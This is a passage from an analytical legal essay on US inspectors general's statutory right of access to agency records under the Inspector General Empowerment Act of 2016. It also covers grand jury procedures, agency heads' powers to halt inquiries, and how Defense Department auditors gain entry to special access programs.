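The clause authorizes an IG "to have timely access to all records" and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to the programs the IG oversees. Congress added the word "timely", which was not in the 1978 version, because delay was the main harm in the Justice Department dispute. But it set no deadline and no penalty for delay. An agency that spends months screening emails can still argue that the request was large and the pace reasonable.

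The IG has this access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", the kind of phrase OLC found missing in 2015. An agency can no longer argue that Congress did not speak clearly, or that a specific secrecy law overrides a general right of access.

The one general exception is for a law enacted by Congress that expressly refers to the IG and limits the IG's right of access. Title III refers to IGs but does not limit their access, and Section 626, the credit law, does not mention them. Most of the 1,000 or more disclosure restrictions that Horowitz's office had identified probably do not qualify either, since their drafters had little reason to mention IGs.

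The words "enacted by Congress", which were not in the rider, matter for secret programs. On its face, the clause does not let an agency withhold a record from its IG because of a regulation, an internal policy or an executive order, including the orders on classification. But Grassley, the bill's chief sponsor, told the Senate in December 2015 that those orders draw on the President's constitutional authority, which the bill did not attempt to limit. His remark is not part of the statute, but no statute can take away a power that the Constitution gives the President. The text therefore gives an IG a strong argument against an official who cites only a classification rule, but a much weaker one if the President has personally ordered that the IG not see something.

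The override also applies only to records of the IG's own agency. The old limits on requests to other agencies remain in the U.S. Code, so the Justice Department IG can obtain an FBI wiretap recording that the Homeland Security IG may be unable to get.

The Act gives an IG who obtains a protected record no authority to publish it if another law forbids publication. It also lets IGs compare one agency's computer records with another's without a formal matching agreement. IGs had previously needed approval from the leaders of the agencies they oversaw, according to a letter from the Project On Government Oversight that Grassley placed in the Congressional Record.

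### Grand jury records

Congress treated grand jury material separately. An IG outside the Justice Department must go through the Attorney General, as follows:

1. The IG asks the head of the IG's own agency for the material.
2. The agency head immediately notifies the Attorney General.
3. The Attorney General has 15 days to grant or deny the request.
4. The agency head tells the IG the result, and the IG may send comments to Congress.
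5. After a denial, the Attorney General has 30 days to send Congress a statement of the reasons.

The Attorney General must grant the request unless access would likely interfere with a criminal case or an undercover operation, reveal a confidential source, seriously threaten national security, or significantly impair the country's trade or economic interests. The statement goes to the judiciary, intelligence and main oversight committees of both chambers, and other appropriate committees.

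This procedure is fairly strong on paper because it sets a 15-day deadline for the Attorney General and a presumption in favor of access. But the statute has no provision for a missed deadline, and the duty to inform Congress begins only when the Attorney General notifies the agency head of a denial. Grassley and Conyers complained in 2014 that officials could hold up a review by not answering, and that remains possible under this procedure.

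The Act exempts the Justice Department's IG from this procedure. That IG relies on the general right of access, which overrides Rule 6(e) because the rule does not mention IGs. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016), Representative Elijah Cummings said that the Justice Department's IG would have "unfettered access" and that the Attorney General could limit access for the other IGs. He said the drafters had worked out the language with both the department and the IGs. The distinction is sensible enough, since the department's own IG oversees the prosecutors who run grand juries, while the other IGs are outside that process.

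### The wiretap and the audit again

In the earlier example, a company transcribed the FBI's recordings of a drug trafficker. Under the 2015 opinion, the OIG could have the recordings for a review of wiretap practice but not for a routine audit of the company's invoices. Under the act, the purpose of the review no longer matters. The recordings are available to the department and relate to a contract that the OIG oversees, and nothing in Title III expressly limits an IG's access. The agent must therefore give them to the auditors, even if the auditors do not suspect fraud.

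The Attorney General might still be able to withhold the recordings. If the trafficker's case were still open, for instance, the separate power over inquiries that require sensitive information could apply. But the Attorney General would have to make that decision on grounds listed in the statute, and an agent could not refuse on their own authority.

Suppose Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigators are helping prosecutors with a grand jury inquiry into illegal dumping and have some of the transcripts in their files. The EPA's IG hears that one of the investigators has leaked a witness's name, and asks the head of the agency for the transcripts on March 1. If the agency head notifies the Attorney General that day, the Attorney General must decide by March 16. The Attorney General could probably deny the request while the dumping case was active, on the ground that access would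 interfere with it. If notice of the denial went out on March 16, Congress would have to receive the reasons by April 15. After the case ended, the Attorney General would need another ground, such as protecting a confidential source.

If the suspected leaker worked for the FBI, the Justice Department's IG could ask for the same transcripts without this procedure.

### How the bill passed

The formula came from the IGs. After the August 2015 hearing on the OLC opinion, Grassley and 11 colleagues asked both the Justice Department and the IGs for legislative language. The IGs replied within two weeks. The department took three months and, according to Grassley, proposed language too narrow to override the opinion. Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times reported in November 2015 that the administration had offered to restore full access for the Justice Department's IG but not for the other 71 IGs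 then in office. By then Grassley had put the core of the IGs' version into a Senate bill, S. 579.

Lichtblau also found that the wider dispute had slowed, hampered or ended at least 20 investigations across the government. In one, the Justice Department OIG was examining drug raids in Honduras in which agents had reportedly killed four unarmed villagers. The office took more than 11 months to get all the emails it wanted from the DEA. A senior department official blamed the DEA's culture at the time rather than the legal restrictions. If the official is right, a better statute might not have prevented the delay.

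S. 579 had broad support in both parties, but its sponsors wanted to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. They made concessions to members of the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees who were concerned about national security information. On December 15, 2015, Minority Leader Harry Reid objected anyway and gave no reason. Section 540, which used much the same formula, became law three days later.

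The House passed its own bill in June 2016. It would have let IGs subpoena testimony from people outside the government, including former employees and contractors. Senator Patrick Leahy opposed this power on Fourth Amendment grounds, and after a year of negotiation Grassley dropped it from the Senate bill.

Senator John McCain, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, objected when Grassley tried again on December 1, 2016. His complaints were mostly about the IG's independence rather than access to records (Congressional Record, 2016). The bill would have replaced an agency head's "general supervision" of the IG with "nominal supervision", and McCain asked why anyone would change the word without some purpose. It would also have restricted the President's ability to put an IG on leave, which he considered probably unconstitutional. He also complained that the Defense Department had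 no exemption from the "timely access" requirement, and he doubted that existing exemptions would cover it.

McCain's objection to the word "nominal" had merit, because the word could have left IGs with almost no supervisor. His objection to the access language was weaker. Grassley replied that the Secretary of Defense could already stop an inquiry to protect national security, that the sponsors had made this power clearer at the committee's request, and that McCain had cleared the same access language a year earlier.

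Their staffs settled the dispute within days. According to the Senate debate in the Congressional Record's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016), Grassley gave up the provisions on leave and some reporting requirements but kept the right of access. The final law also omits the change to "nominal supervision." The House passed the new text on December 8 and the Senate on December 9.

| Subject | House bill, June 2016 | Final law, December 2016 |
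|---|---|---|
| Secrecy laws | Overridden unless they name the IG and limit access | Same |
| Grand jury requests from other IGs | Attorney General decides within 15 days | Same, but the intelligence committees also hear of denials |
| Justice Department IG's access to grand jury records | Stated outright | Follows from the general right and the exemption |
| Testimony from people outside government | Subpoena, subject to review by three IGs and the Attorney General | No new power |
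| Agency heads' power to deny information | No change | Extended for several agencies and created for the Energy Department |

### A stronger power to withhold

The last row reflects the concessions of December 2015, which are in section 6 of the Act. To protect certain sensitive information, the heads of the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security Departments could already stop their IGs from carrying out an audit or investigation or issuing a subpoena. Section 6 also lets them stop an IG from "accessing information" of that kind. It makes a similar change for the IGs of certain intelligence agencies.

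Grassley said this only clarified an existing power, while Senator Ron Johnson, who managed the bill in committee, told the Senate that it "actually enhances" the agency heads' authority. Both descriptions are partly right. The new right of access is subject only to statutes that expressly limit an IG's access, and the old provisions were worded as powers to stop inquiries. An IG might have argued that a power to stop an audit was not a limit on access and so did not override the new right. Section 6 rules out that argument. The Justice Department may not have needed it, since OLC decided in April 2016 that the Attorney General's existing power fell "comfortably" within the identical exception in the rider.

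In practice, though, an agency head can now let a review continue but withhold the records it depends on. An agency head may find this easier than stopping the review because it is less drastic.

The Act expanded IG access elsewhere, but it gave the Secretary of Energy a new power to deny the department's IG access to Restricted Data (a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design), nuclear safeguards information, and intelligence or counterintelligence. The Secretary must find that the denial is necessary to protect national security, or to prevent significant harm to national security interests, and must give the IG written reasons within seven days. The IG then has 30 days to send Congress a statement.

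### Records outside the agency

The Act covers only materials "available to" the agency and does not define the phrase. If a contractor keeps test results on its own servers, but the contract entitles the agency to inspect them, an IG could reasonably argue that they are available. That argument is much harder to make if the contract gives the agency no such right.

An IG can subpoena a contractor's documents, and so has more subpoena power over the company than over the agency that hired it. But a subpoena for documents does not require anyone to explain them, and Congress left the power to compel testimony out of the 2016 Act.

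The IGs had given Grassley a list of cases in which they could have used that power. In one, a small business won a $1.5 million Peace Corps contract and let a large subcontractor do nearly all the work, which the contracting program did not allow. The subcontractor had no contract with the agency, and the OIG had no way to obtain statements from it. In another, the Justice Department OIG wanted to question a retired US attorney about Operation Fast and Furious, but he declined.

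The Defense Department's IG had been able to subpoena testimony since 2010. By December 2015, the IG had considered eight requests and approved six, but only two witnesses received subpoenas because the other four agreed to talk first. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the power works mainly as a threat and that Leahy's fear of a "blank check" was overstated, at least for an office with strict internal rules.

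IGs have even less access to White House records. *White House Inspection* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, notes that no IG has authority to investigate wrongdoing in the White House. If a White House official emails an agency about one of its programs, the agency's IG can request the email because a copy is available to the agency. The Act does not cover messages that never leave the White House, since they are not available to any agency.

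### Claims of privilege

Agencies sometimes withhold records from IGs as privileged, for example because they contain legal advice. The Act does not mention privileges, but its text favors the IG because it overrides every other provision of law except certain acts of Congress, and attorney-client privilege comes from court decisions. Representative Mark Meadows also said the problems the House bill was meant to solve included what he called a "phony attorney-client privilege claim" by the Chemical Safety Board.

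Executive privilege is more difficult. The President claims it under the Constitution to keep some executive branch information from Congress and the courts. An IG is part of the executive branch, so giving the IG a record does not by itself breach that confidentiality. Agencies worry more about what happens to the record afterward.

*Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the Texas Law Review, warns that agencies may now resist giving records to their IGs because doing so could cause them to lose a later privilege claim. It traces this worry to the litigation over Fast and Furious. The Justice Department had given its OIG full access to its records, and the OIG quoted some of them in a public report. When a House committee sued for documents over which the President had claimed privilege, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled for the committee, partly because the OIG's report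 had already disclosed so much about the same subject.

That prediction about incentives is plausible. Some offices had already made arrangements to reduce the risk. The Interior Department, for instance, agreed not to withhold privileged documents from its OIG as long as it could identify them first, and the OIG referred congressional requests for them back to the department. The Project On Government Oversight had urged Congress to specify that an agency does not waive a privilege by giving records to its IG. The final law has no such provision, although it would have done IGs no harm and would have removed one of the more credible excuses for denying them records.

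### What an IG can do about a refusal

An IG who is refused a record follows much the same procedure as in 1978, reporting the refusal to the agency head or, in serious cases, sending a seven-day letter. The acting IG of the EPA sent one in November 2019. An EPA OIG memorandum published with it called the IG Act "unambiguous" in requiring timely access.

The 2016 Act added a requirement that each IG report to Congress twice a year on any incident in which the agency restricted or significantly delayed access to information, including the agency's justification. This makes it harder for an agency to prolong a dispute in private, though Congress may not learn of a refusal for several months.

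The temporary rider was stricter in some ways, because it set a five-day deadline for reporting failures to comply and carried penalties for misusing funds. The Act's permanent right of access has neither, so an official who wrongly withholds a record from an IG faces no specific penalty under the Act.

No court appears to have ordered an agency to give records to its own IG under the access clause. The IG Act lets courts enforce only subpoenas, which IGs cannot issue to federal agencies. The Fast and Furious case reached a judge because a House committee sued to get the records for itself. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* therefore describes an IG's influence as based on norms rather than formal powers. It notes that an IG can publish findings, attract press coverage, refer crimes to prosecutors and appeal to sympathetic members of Congress.

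Without court review, the executive branch mostly interprets the right of access for itself. OLC decided what section 540 meant in April 2016, and a new dispute over "timely" or "available to" would probably go to the same office.

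## When an agency head may stop an inspector general

The most important laws that can still limit an IG's access under the 2016 Act let certain agency heads stop an inquiry or deny the IG information, mainly on national security grounds. Congress has given this prohibition power to the heads of most agencies that keep many secrets. Its best-documented use delayed a finished report by seven months. Informal pressure is harder to track because an official who only hints at using the power doesn't have to tell Congress.

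### The Defense Department version

Section 408(b) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the Secretary of Defense's power over the department-wide IG. It covers inquiries that require access to information about any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans;
- intelligence;
- counterintelligence;
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department have under way;
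- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

The last category is broad enough that a Secretary could probably fit almost any SAP into it.

For these inquiries, Congress put the IG under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control", which is much tighter than the usual "general supervision". On its face, the phrase lets the Secretary instruct the IG, for example to narrow a review, without a special finding. The Secretary may also prohibit the IG from starting, continuing or finishing an audit or investigation, from issuing a subpoena, or, since the 2016 Act, from seeing the information, but only after determining that the prohibition is necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States.

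Under the statute, the Secretary can forbid an inquiry only after the IG has decided to pursue it, and so can't declare a subject off limits in advance. Only the Secretary holds this power, so a program manager who wants to keep inspectors out has to use the Pentagon's internal objection procedure, covered in the next section. But no other official has to agree with the Secretary's finding, and the prohibition has no expiry date.

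The IG must send a statement about the Secretary's decision to the armed services committees and other appropriate committees of Congress within 30 days of the decision. The Secretary then has 30 days from that statement to send the committees the reasons.

Suppose the IG decides to audit payments in a secret satellite program, and the Secretary forbids the audit on March 1. The IG's statement to Congress is due March 31, and the Secretary's reasons are due 30 days after the IG sends it. If the IG sends the statement on March 31, the Secretary has until April 30. If the IG sends it on March 3, the Secretary has until April 2. The audit stays stopped throughout, and the committees cannot restart it by objecting. They would have to persuade the Secretary or use other leverage, such as the department's budget.

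### How the other versions differ

The versions for Justice (5 U.S.C. § 413), Treasury (5 U.S.C. § 412, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of the Treasury*) and Homeland Security (5 U.S.C. § 417, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security*) follow the same general plan as the Pentagon's. The versions for the CIA (50 U.S.C. § 3517) and the intelligence community IG (50 U.S.C. § 3033) are designed differently. The IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies are covered by 5 U.S.C. § 415. The Energy Department's version (5 U.S.C. § 421) lets the Secretary deny certain information but not stop an inquiry.

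| Inspector general | Who decides | Required finding: the prohibition is necessary to... | Who is told, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Secretary of Defense | preserve national security interests | IG tells Congress within 30 days; Secretary sends reasons within 30 days after that |
| Justice | Attorney General | prevent disclosure of covered information, or significant impairment to national interests | Attorney General gives IG written reasons, with no deadline; IG sends Congress a copy within 30 days |
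| Treasury | Secretary of the Treasury | same as Justice | same as Justice |
| Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | prevent disclosure of covered information, preserve national security, or prevent significant impairment to US interests | Secretary gives IG written reasons within 7 days; IG sends Congress a copy and a response within 30 days |
| CIA | CIA Director | protect vital national security interests | Director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days and informs IG at the same time |
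| Intelligence community | Director of National Intelligence | same as CIA | same as CIA |
| NSA, DIA, NGA and NRO | Secretary of Defense, consulting the Director of National Intelligence | same as CIA | Secretary sends reasons to the armed services and intelligence committees within 7 days and informs IG at the same time |
| Energy | Secretary of Energy | protect national security, or prevent significant impairment to national security interests | Secretary gives IG written reasons within 7 days; IG sends Congress a statement within 30 days |

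The Justice Department's test for stopping its inspector general is among the easiest to meet. The Attorney General need only find that a prohibition is necessary to prevent the disclosure of information on a covered subject. Those subjects include any ongoing civil or criminal case, undercover operations and confidential sources, and the information need not concern national security. Treasury's covered subjects include policy deliberations that could move markets, and Homeland Security's include matters that the Secretary judges to be a threat to people under Secret Service protection.

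The intelligence agencies' versions have no list of subjects, but they require the agency head to find that "vital" national security interests are at stake. When Congress created the CIA's statutory IG in 1989, *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser 1989) concluded that the office had less autonomy than those under the IG Act. That comparison is less clear now, at least for access to records. Congress's 2016 changes did not amend the CIA or intelligence community versions, so those two directors can stop an inquiry but have no express power to let it continue while denying records. A CIA IG who has tried every alternative and still cannot get significant documents must immediately report this to the intelligence committees.

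At the four defense intelligence agencies, by contrast, the Secretary of Defense can deny the agency's IG any information available to the agency, whatever its subject. The Secretary can also restrict the department-wide IG, so one official could keep both the NSA's IG and the department's from examining an NSA program.

The agencies that handle the most closely held secrets give Congress an explanation soonest. But their IGs receive a copy of the reasons only as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allows, so they may have to comment on an explanation they have not fully seen. Homeland Security's rule is slower but better in this respect, because its IG gets the reasons in writing and must tell Congress whether they are convincing.

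The Postal Service's governors may also stop their inspector general, and the Federal Reserve's chairman may do so in matters involving market-moving deliberations or serious threats to national security. But Congress has not treated this power as essential for every office with sensitive files. The Treasury Secretary may not use it against the separate IG who oversees the Internal Revenue Service.

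### Attorney General Reno's order

In 1996 the *San Jose Mercury News* published a series alleging that US officials had ignored or protected California drug dealers with ties to the Contras, rebels who had fought Nicaragua's government. The Justice Department's IG, Michael Bromwich, investigated the department's role for 15 months. He signed the report on December 17, 1997, and planned to release it the next day. His office's report, *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), came out the following July with an epilogue explaining the delay.

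The difficulty concerned Oscar Danilo Blandon, a trafficker whose light sentence had attracted suspicion. The OIG found that he had received it for helping prosecutors and found no sign that the CIA had intervened. The DEA stopped using Blandon as an informant after the newspaper series but reactivated him in September 1997 for a new case. To protect his credibility, he told the new targets that he had cooperated against only one dealer, Ricky Ross. The report would have shown that he had informed on many others.

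The OIG had sent a draft to the DEA and prosecutors in November. It learned of their objection on December 8, ten days before the planned release. Bromwich replied that much of Blandon's cooperation was already on the public record, that he would be in danger with or without the report, and that holding it back would encourage talk of a cover-up. The Deputy Attorney General recommended a delay anyway, and Attorney General Janet Reno invoked the prohibition power by letter on January 23, 1998. She lifted the order on July 14, and the OIG published the report unchanged. In *CIA Crack Cocaine Report* (1998), Reno said the delay had protected an undercover agent, an informant and the informant's family.

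This is about as strong an example as defenders of the power could cite, because the danger was specific, the order ended when the danger did, and nobody altered the findings. Bromwich thought the DEA should have consulted his office properly before reactivating Blandon, but he did not accuse Reno of trying to suppress the report.

Some features of the case are less reassuring. The DEA and the San Diego prosecutors, who asked for the delay, had themselves worked with Blandon. The report was also five weeks late by the time Reno signed her letter, which means that the formal procedure for telling Congress covered only part of the delay. (Reno's own statement dates her decision to December, but the OIG dates the letter to January 23.)

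The case also reveals little about denials of access, since the OIG had already seen the evidence. It isn't clear that the statute covers publication, because it mentions stopping an IG from "completing" an investigation but not from releasing the results. Reno could perhaps have relied on her general "authority, direction, and control" over sensitive inquiries.

In *Reno withholds inspector general report on CIA and drugs*, an Associated Press report from the day of the order, Sniffen (1998) wrote that no attorney general had invoked the provision before. In 2015 Brian told the Senate that attorneys general appeared to have used it rarely. Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office (2026) said that no Homeland Security secretary had ever invoked that department's version.

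These statements cover only two departments and don't establish how often other agency heads have used the power. The intelligence agencies send their reasons to Congress in classified form, so there might be no public record of their using it. Brian asked Congress to have the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, review how agency heads had used the power.

### The President's control of classified information

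The constitutional argument for this power predates the IG Act. Brian recounted that in 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel objected to the bill on separation of powers grounds. The office thought it was unconstitutional to make IGs report to both the agency head and Congress, and it opposed giving them "unrestricted access" to executive branch information. Under this argument, the President must be able to decide who sees the executive branch's secrets because he is commander in chief and runs that branch.

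Supporters of this view often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. The Navy had refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. It wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

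On a broad reading of *Egan*, Congress could not force the President to show classified information to an IG whom the President had not approved. The prohibition power would then keep the IG Act within constitutional limits. But *Egan* was a dispute about what an existing statute allowed the board to review, and the Court was not considering a law that ordered the President to share secrets. The Court also wrote that courts are reluctant to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". That qualification suggests that Congress has some say, and that the President's authority over classified information may exist without a statute but still be limited by one.

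The narrower reading is more persuasive, especially for IGs. A classified file given to an IG stays within the executive branch, with an official whom the President can remove. Even the broad reading would mainly protect the President's decisions. It offers less support for a Secretary who stops an inquiry for departmental reasons. Secretaries normally act on the President's behalf, however, and could claim to be doing so here.

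Repealing the prohibition power might help IGs less than its critics expect. A President who believed in the broad reading could still order an agency to withhold a file, but without the statute no one would have to make a finding or tell Congress by a deadline. The Justice Department OIG saw some value in the provision during its dispute with the FBI, arguing that the "exacting procedures" confirmed that only the Attorney General, not the FBI, could deny it documents. It also accepted that premature disclosure of some of the department's information could threaten national interests.

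The power also has a practical justification, because each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely and an inspector's interviews could alert the targets of an undercover operation. These risks are a good reason to let an agency head delay an inquiry or temporarily withhold a report. They are a weaker reason to deny information to everyone in the OIG indefinitely, since the agency could limit access to a few vetted inspectors.

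### When the decision maker is under inquiry

The most serious objection to the power is that an agency head can use it to stop an inquiry into their own conduct. None of the versions requires the agency head to let someone else make that decision. The Secretary of Defense must consult the Director of National Intelligence before stopping an IG at one of the four defense intelligence agencies, but does not need the Director's agreement.

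Congress has addressed the CIA Director's conflicts of interest elsewhere in the CIA statute. When an employee brings the IG a complaint on an urgent matter intended for Congress, the IG normally forwards it through the Director. If the Director decides this would create a conflict of interest, the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence instead. There seems to be little reason to provide this protection for forwarding a complaint but not for halting an investigation. But the safeguard relies on the CIA Director to recognize the conflict.

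Defenders can reply that an agency head who abuses the power has to explain it to Congress. A Secretary who ended an investigation of a friend's contract would risk hearings and bad press, which may be one reason known uses are rare. At the CIA, the IG must also notify the intelligence committees immediately when an inquiry should focus on a Senate-confirmed official, such as the Director. The committees should therefore hear about an investigation of the Director even if the Director then stops it.

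Notifying Congress provides some check on the agency head, but a weak one when few people can discuss the subject. Members cannot easily dispute the decision in public when the program's existence is secret. They also learn only what the agency head chose to write down, which may differ from what the inquiry would have found.

### Pressure without an order

An IG may also hold back without an order. In 2006 David Laufman, a nominee for Defense Department IG, told senators that the Secretary's special powers required the IG to consult the Pentagon before issuing a report on sensitive national security matters. Senator Carl Levin opposed the nomination because of this answer, according to Brian. The statute contains no explicit duty to consult, but Laufman's reading had some basis because the IG works under the Secretary's "direction" on such matters. An IG who took the same view might soften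 a report before the Secretary asked for anything.

A more direct case arose at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in early 2026. NBC News' *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026) reported that, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth, the department's general counsel had warned the OIG that Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, could end its inquiries. Duckworth wrote to Noem that the lawyer had "reminded" OIG staff of section 417 in at least one email. The department also asked for a list of every active audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. In a passage of the letter quoted by her office, Duckworth called the unprompted reminder "a clearly implied, unspoken threat".

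The general counsel, James Percival, replied that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt anything. The Hill reported that he wanted the list so that Noem could evaluate "whether it might ever be appropriate to exercise that power". A Secretary does need to know about an inquiry to use the power on it, but section 417 does not require the IG to supply such a list. The section applies only to inquiries that need certain sensitive information, so the department could have asked the IG to identify just those. A complete list could also warn officials that they or their colleagues were under criminal investigation.

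Duckworth suspected that this pressure explained why the IG, Joseph Cuffari, had declined to open the investigations she wanted into immigration agents' use of force. That is possible, but IGs turn down requests for many reasons, including a lack of staff. When an inquiry never starts, there is little evidence of why, so informal pressure is hard to prove.

The department was also refusing to give Cuffari records. He asked Noem for help in December 2025, and Percival answered on January 30 that the OIG would first have to justify its requests further under a test with "six distinct variables". Cuffari complained to Congress in a letter that Welch and Blumenthal (2026) date to March 2. He called the test "manufactured" and pointed out that Percival had cited no law limiting the IG's access and that Noem had not invoked her statutory power (DHS OIG, 2026).

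If that account is right, the department withheld records without the finding or written notice that section 417 requires, so the IG's formal response to Congress was never triggered. Cuffari had to raise the matter himself. Such policies can continue to have effects after the officials who made them leave. In August 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the IG was still blaming a policy from Noem's tenure for obstructing a review.

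The IG's twice-yearly report to Congress is a partial check on informal pressure. It must also describe "any attempt" by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, which could include a threatening reminder. But the IG decides what counts as interference, and an IG who has quietly dropped an inquiry to avoid a fight has little reason to report the pressure.

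## How defense inspectors get into special access programs

An auditor in the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General who wants records from a special access program (SAP) faces two sets of rules. One gives her office a right to the records, which only the Secretary of Defense may withhold. The other governs who may enter each program and lets an approving official reject her for lacking a need to know. The published rules do not make clear which set prevails when they conflict. The most sensible reading is that officials may reject a particular auditor but may not deny access to the whole office.

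Suppose an inspector is checking whether a contractor overcharged the government for flight tests of a new drone. An acknowledged special access program protects the drone, so she knows the program exists. She has a Top Secret clearance, but nobody has read her into it.

### The request for records

Her right to the invoices comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024), or Instruction 7050.03, which Robert Storch, then the IG, approved himself. It requires that OIG staff have timely access to every record that relates to the office's work and is available to any part of the department, "regardless of classification". This includes privileged material, such as advice from the department's own lawyers. The instruction also states that releasing such material to the OIG does not waive the privilege, but Congress left that assurance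 out of the 2016 Act, and a court might not honor it.

No official, employee, contractor or service member may refuse the auditor except on grounds in the IG Act. For a secret program, the most important ground is the Secretary's statutory power to protect national security. A program manager who wants to withhold the invoices therefore has to persuade the head of the relevant component (a military service, defense agency or other part of the department) to object, and then the Secretary has to agree.

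The component head must send the objection to the IG in writing within 15 workdays of receiving the request, and the IG then has 15 workdays to get it to the Secretary. If the auditor asks for the invoices on Monday, March 2, the objection is due on March 23. If it arrives that day, the Secretary must have it by April 13. The instruction sets no deadline for the Secretary's answer and no penalty for a late objection. This still improves on the Justice Department's old practice, under which officials could stall a review by never answering, because a component that hasn't answered by March 23 has missed a deadline.

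However, OIG staff may obtain copies only after officials have validated their "security clearances and access", and for a SAP, "access" means being read in to the program. Components must grant requests from staff who are eligible under "applicable security policy", which includes the SAP admission rules. The auditor must therefore also send a program access request, DD Form 2835, to the department-wide SAPCO, the office that administers SAPs.

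The previous version of the instruction provided for "expeditious and unrestricted access" but had a similar condition. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013) concluded that the IG was well placed to oversee the Pentagon's classified programs. That was true for ordinary classified files, but the title overstated access to SAPs, where the condition can determine whether an inspector sees anything.

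### Nomination and vetting

Under the Department of Defense's SAP security manual, which took effect in January 2025, someone already in the program must nominate the auditor and explain on the form why she needs to join. An OIG colleague who has worked on the drone program could do this. If the OIG has nobody in the program, she needs a nomination from someone outside the office, such as a program employee or an official at a SAPCO.

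Her nomination then goes through these steps:

1. She completes a screening questionnaire about possible security risks, such as close relationships with foreign nationals. It stays valid for a year.
2. A vetting official checks that the package is complete, that her clearance is final and that she is enrolled in continuous vetting, a system of ongoing background checks. This official can ask for further review but cannot reject her.
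3. The program's security officer or its government manager considers whether she has a need to know, and records agreement or disagreement.
4. The access approval authority accepts or rejects her, giving reasons for any rejection.
5. She signs a nondisclosure agreement and receives a briefing on what the program protects.

Oversight is a valid reason for admission, but the Department of Defense's SAP policy also limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary", and some programs cap the number of people admitted. A manager who wants to keep an auditor out can cite either limit without mentioning the audit.

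An inspector who joins a program also becomes subject to random polygraph tests on counterintelligence questions. Under the Department of Defense's companion instruction, these tests may not be the only basis for admitting anyone, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may make a polygraph a condition of entry. If she refuses a test after joining, officials must suspend her access immediately.

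The manual lets a program's security officer suspend someone's access after consulting the access approval authority. This is a reasonable precaution against spies, but it means that the security officer of a program under audit could interrupt the inspector's work. The manual requires a written notice with reasons, and the inspector may reply in writing. The component's SAPCO then decides whether to revoke her access, and she can ask for reconsideration.

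An auditor has less protection if officials reject her at the outset for lacking a need to know. That decision is final, although her nominator may send more justification to the same approval authority. This is fair enough for most employees, because it means only that their work does not require the information. But officials who dispute an auditor's need to know may really be disputing whether the audit should take place.

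### Who approves the request

The Defense Department distinguishes between two groups of programs. Joint Force Integration SAPs are meant for relatively wide sharing across the armed forces. Strategic Enabler SAPs protect capabilities that "enable strategic competition", and fewer people may approve access to them. The Department of Defense assigns approval for its own personnel as follows:

| Type of program | Who may approve access |
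|---|---|
| Joint Force Integration SAP | Officials designated by a component, at the lowest practical level |
| Strategic Enabler SAP | A SAPCO director, SAPCO staff with delegated authority, or the program manager |
| Waived SAP | A SAPCO director, or a deputy or alternate whom the director designates |
| Archived SAP | The SAPCOs that used or oversaw the program, or the department-wide SAPCO |
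| Any defense SAP | The director of the department-wide SAPCO, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary withholds this authority |

The second row is the most worrying for the OIG. If the drone were a Strategic Enabler program, its own manager could in principle decide whether to give the auditor access.

The last row probably matters more for OIG staff. Under Instruction 7050.03, their requests go to the department-wide SAPCO, whose director can approve entry to nearly any defense SAP. The director is also responsible for components without their own SAPCO, which probably include the OIG. Because the director reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, a program manager's objection should be only advisory.

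This is a real safeguard, but the director is not neutral. The same official manages the SAP system from day to day, oversees some of the programs and chairs the working group of SAPCO directors. The rules also give the director no specific standard for handling an inspector's request. They do have a passage on the Government Accountability Office, which lets approval authorities admit its staff for specific projects, usually after the director has consulted the leaders of the defense committees. The rules have no similar passage for OIG staff, although OIG staff do not need that consultation.

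### How far one approval reaches

Every umbrella, compartment and sub-compartment counts as a separate SAP. Some of these exist only to organize the others. The secrets are in what the department calls content SAPs, which have no other SAPs beneath them.

The drone might belong to an umbrella for aircraft and, within it, a compartment for unmanned aircraft, with separate sub-compartments for its engine and radar. If officials admit the auditor to the compartment, she normally gets access to both sub-compartments. If they admit her only to the engine sub-compartment, she will see only the engine invoices and can't tell whether the contractor billed the same flight hours again under radar testing.

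The OIG therefore has good reason to request the highest level of access that an audit can justify, though approving officials have some reason to prefer the lowest because they have to limit the number of people with access. The Department of Defense also has a process that lets certain specialists see only as much as their work requires, without a detailed briefing. The department's examples of such work include joint inspections and contract audits by the Defense Contract Audit Agency, a separate body that checks contractors' costs. This process could give an inspector access sooner, but someone else would have to judge how much she needed to see before she knew what the program contained.

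The Department of Defense also restricts auditors by not allowing eligibility reciprocity for Strategic Enabler SAPs. Someone who belongs to one Joint Force Integration SAP can usually rely on that earlier eligibility decision when applying to a similar one, as long as she has a need to know and no new information has come up. An audit comparing costs across six Strategic Enabler SAPs, however, could require six separate eligibility decisions for the same auditor.

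Waived SAPs have tighter access controls than other unacknowledged programs, but these rules do not bar the OIG from them. The waiver reduces reporting to Congress without reducing the IG's rights.

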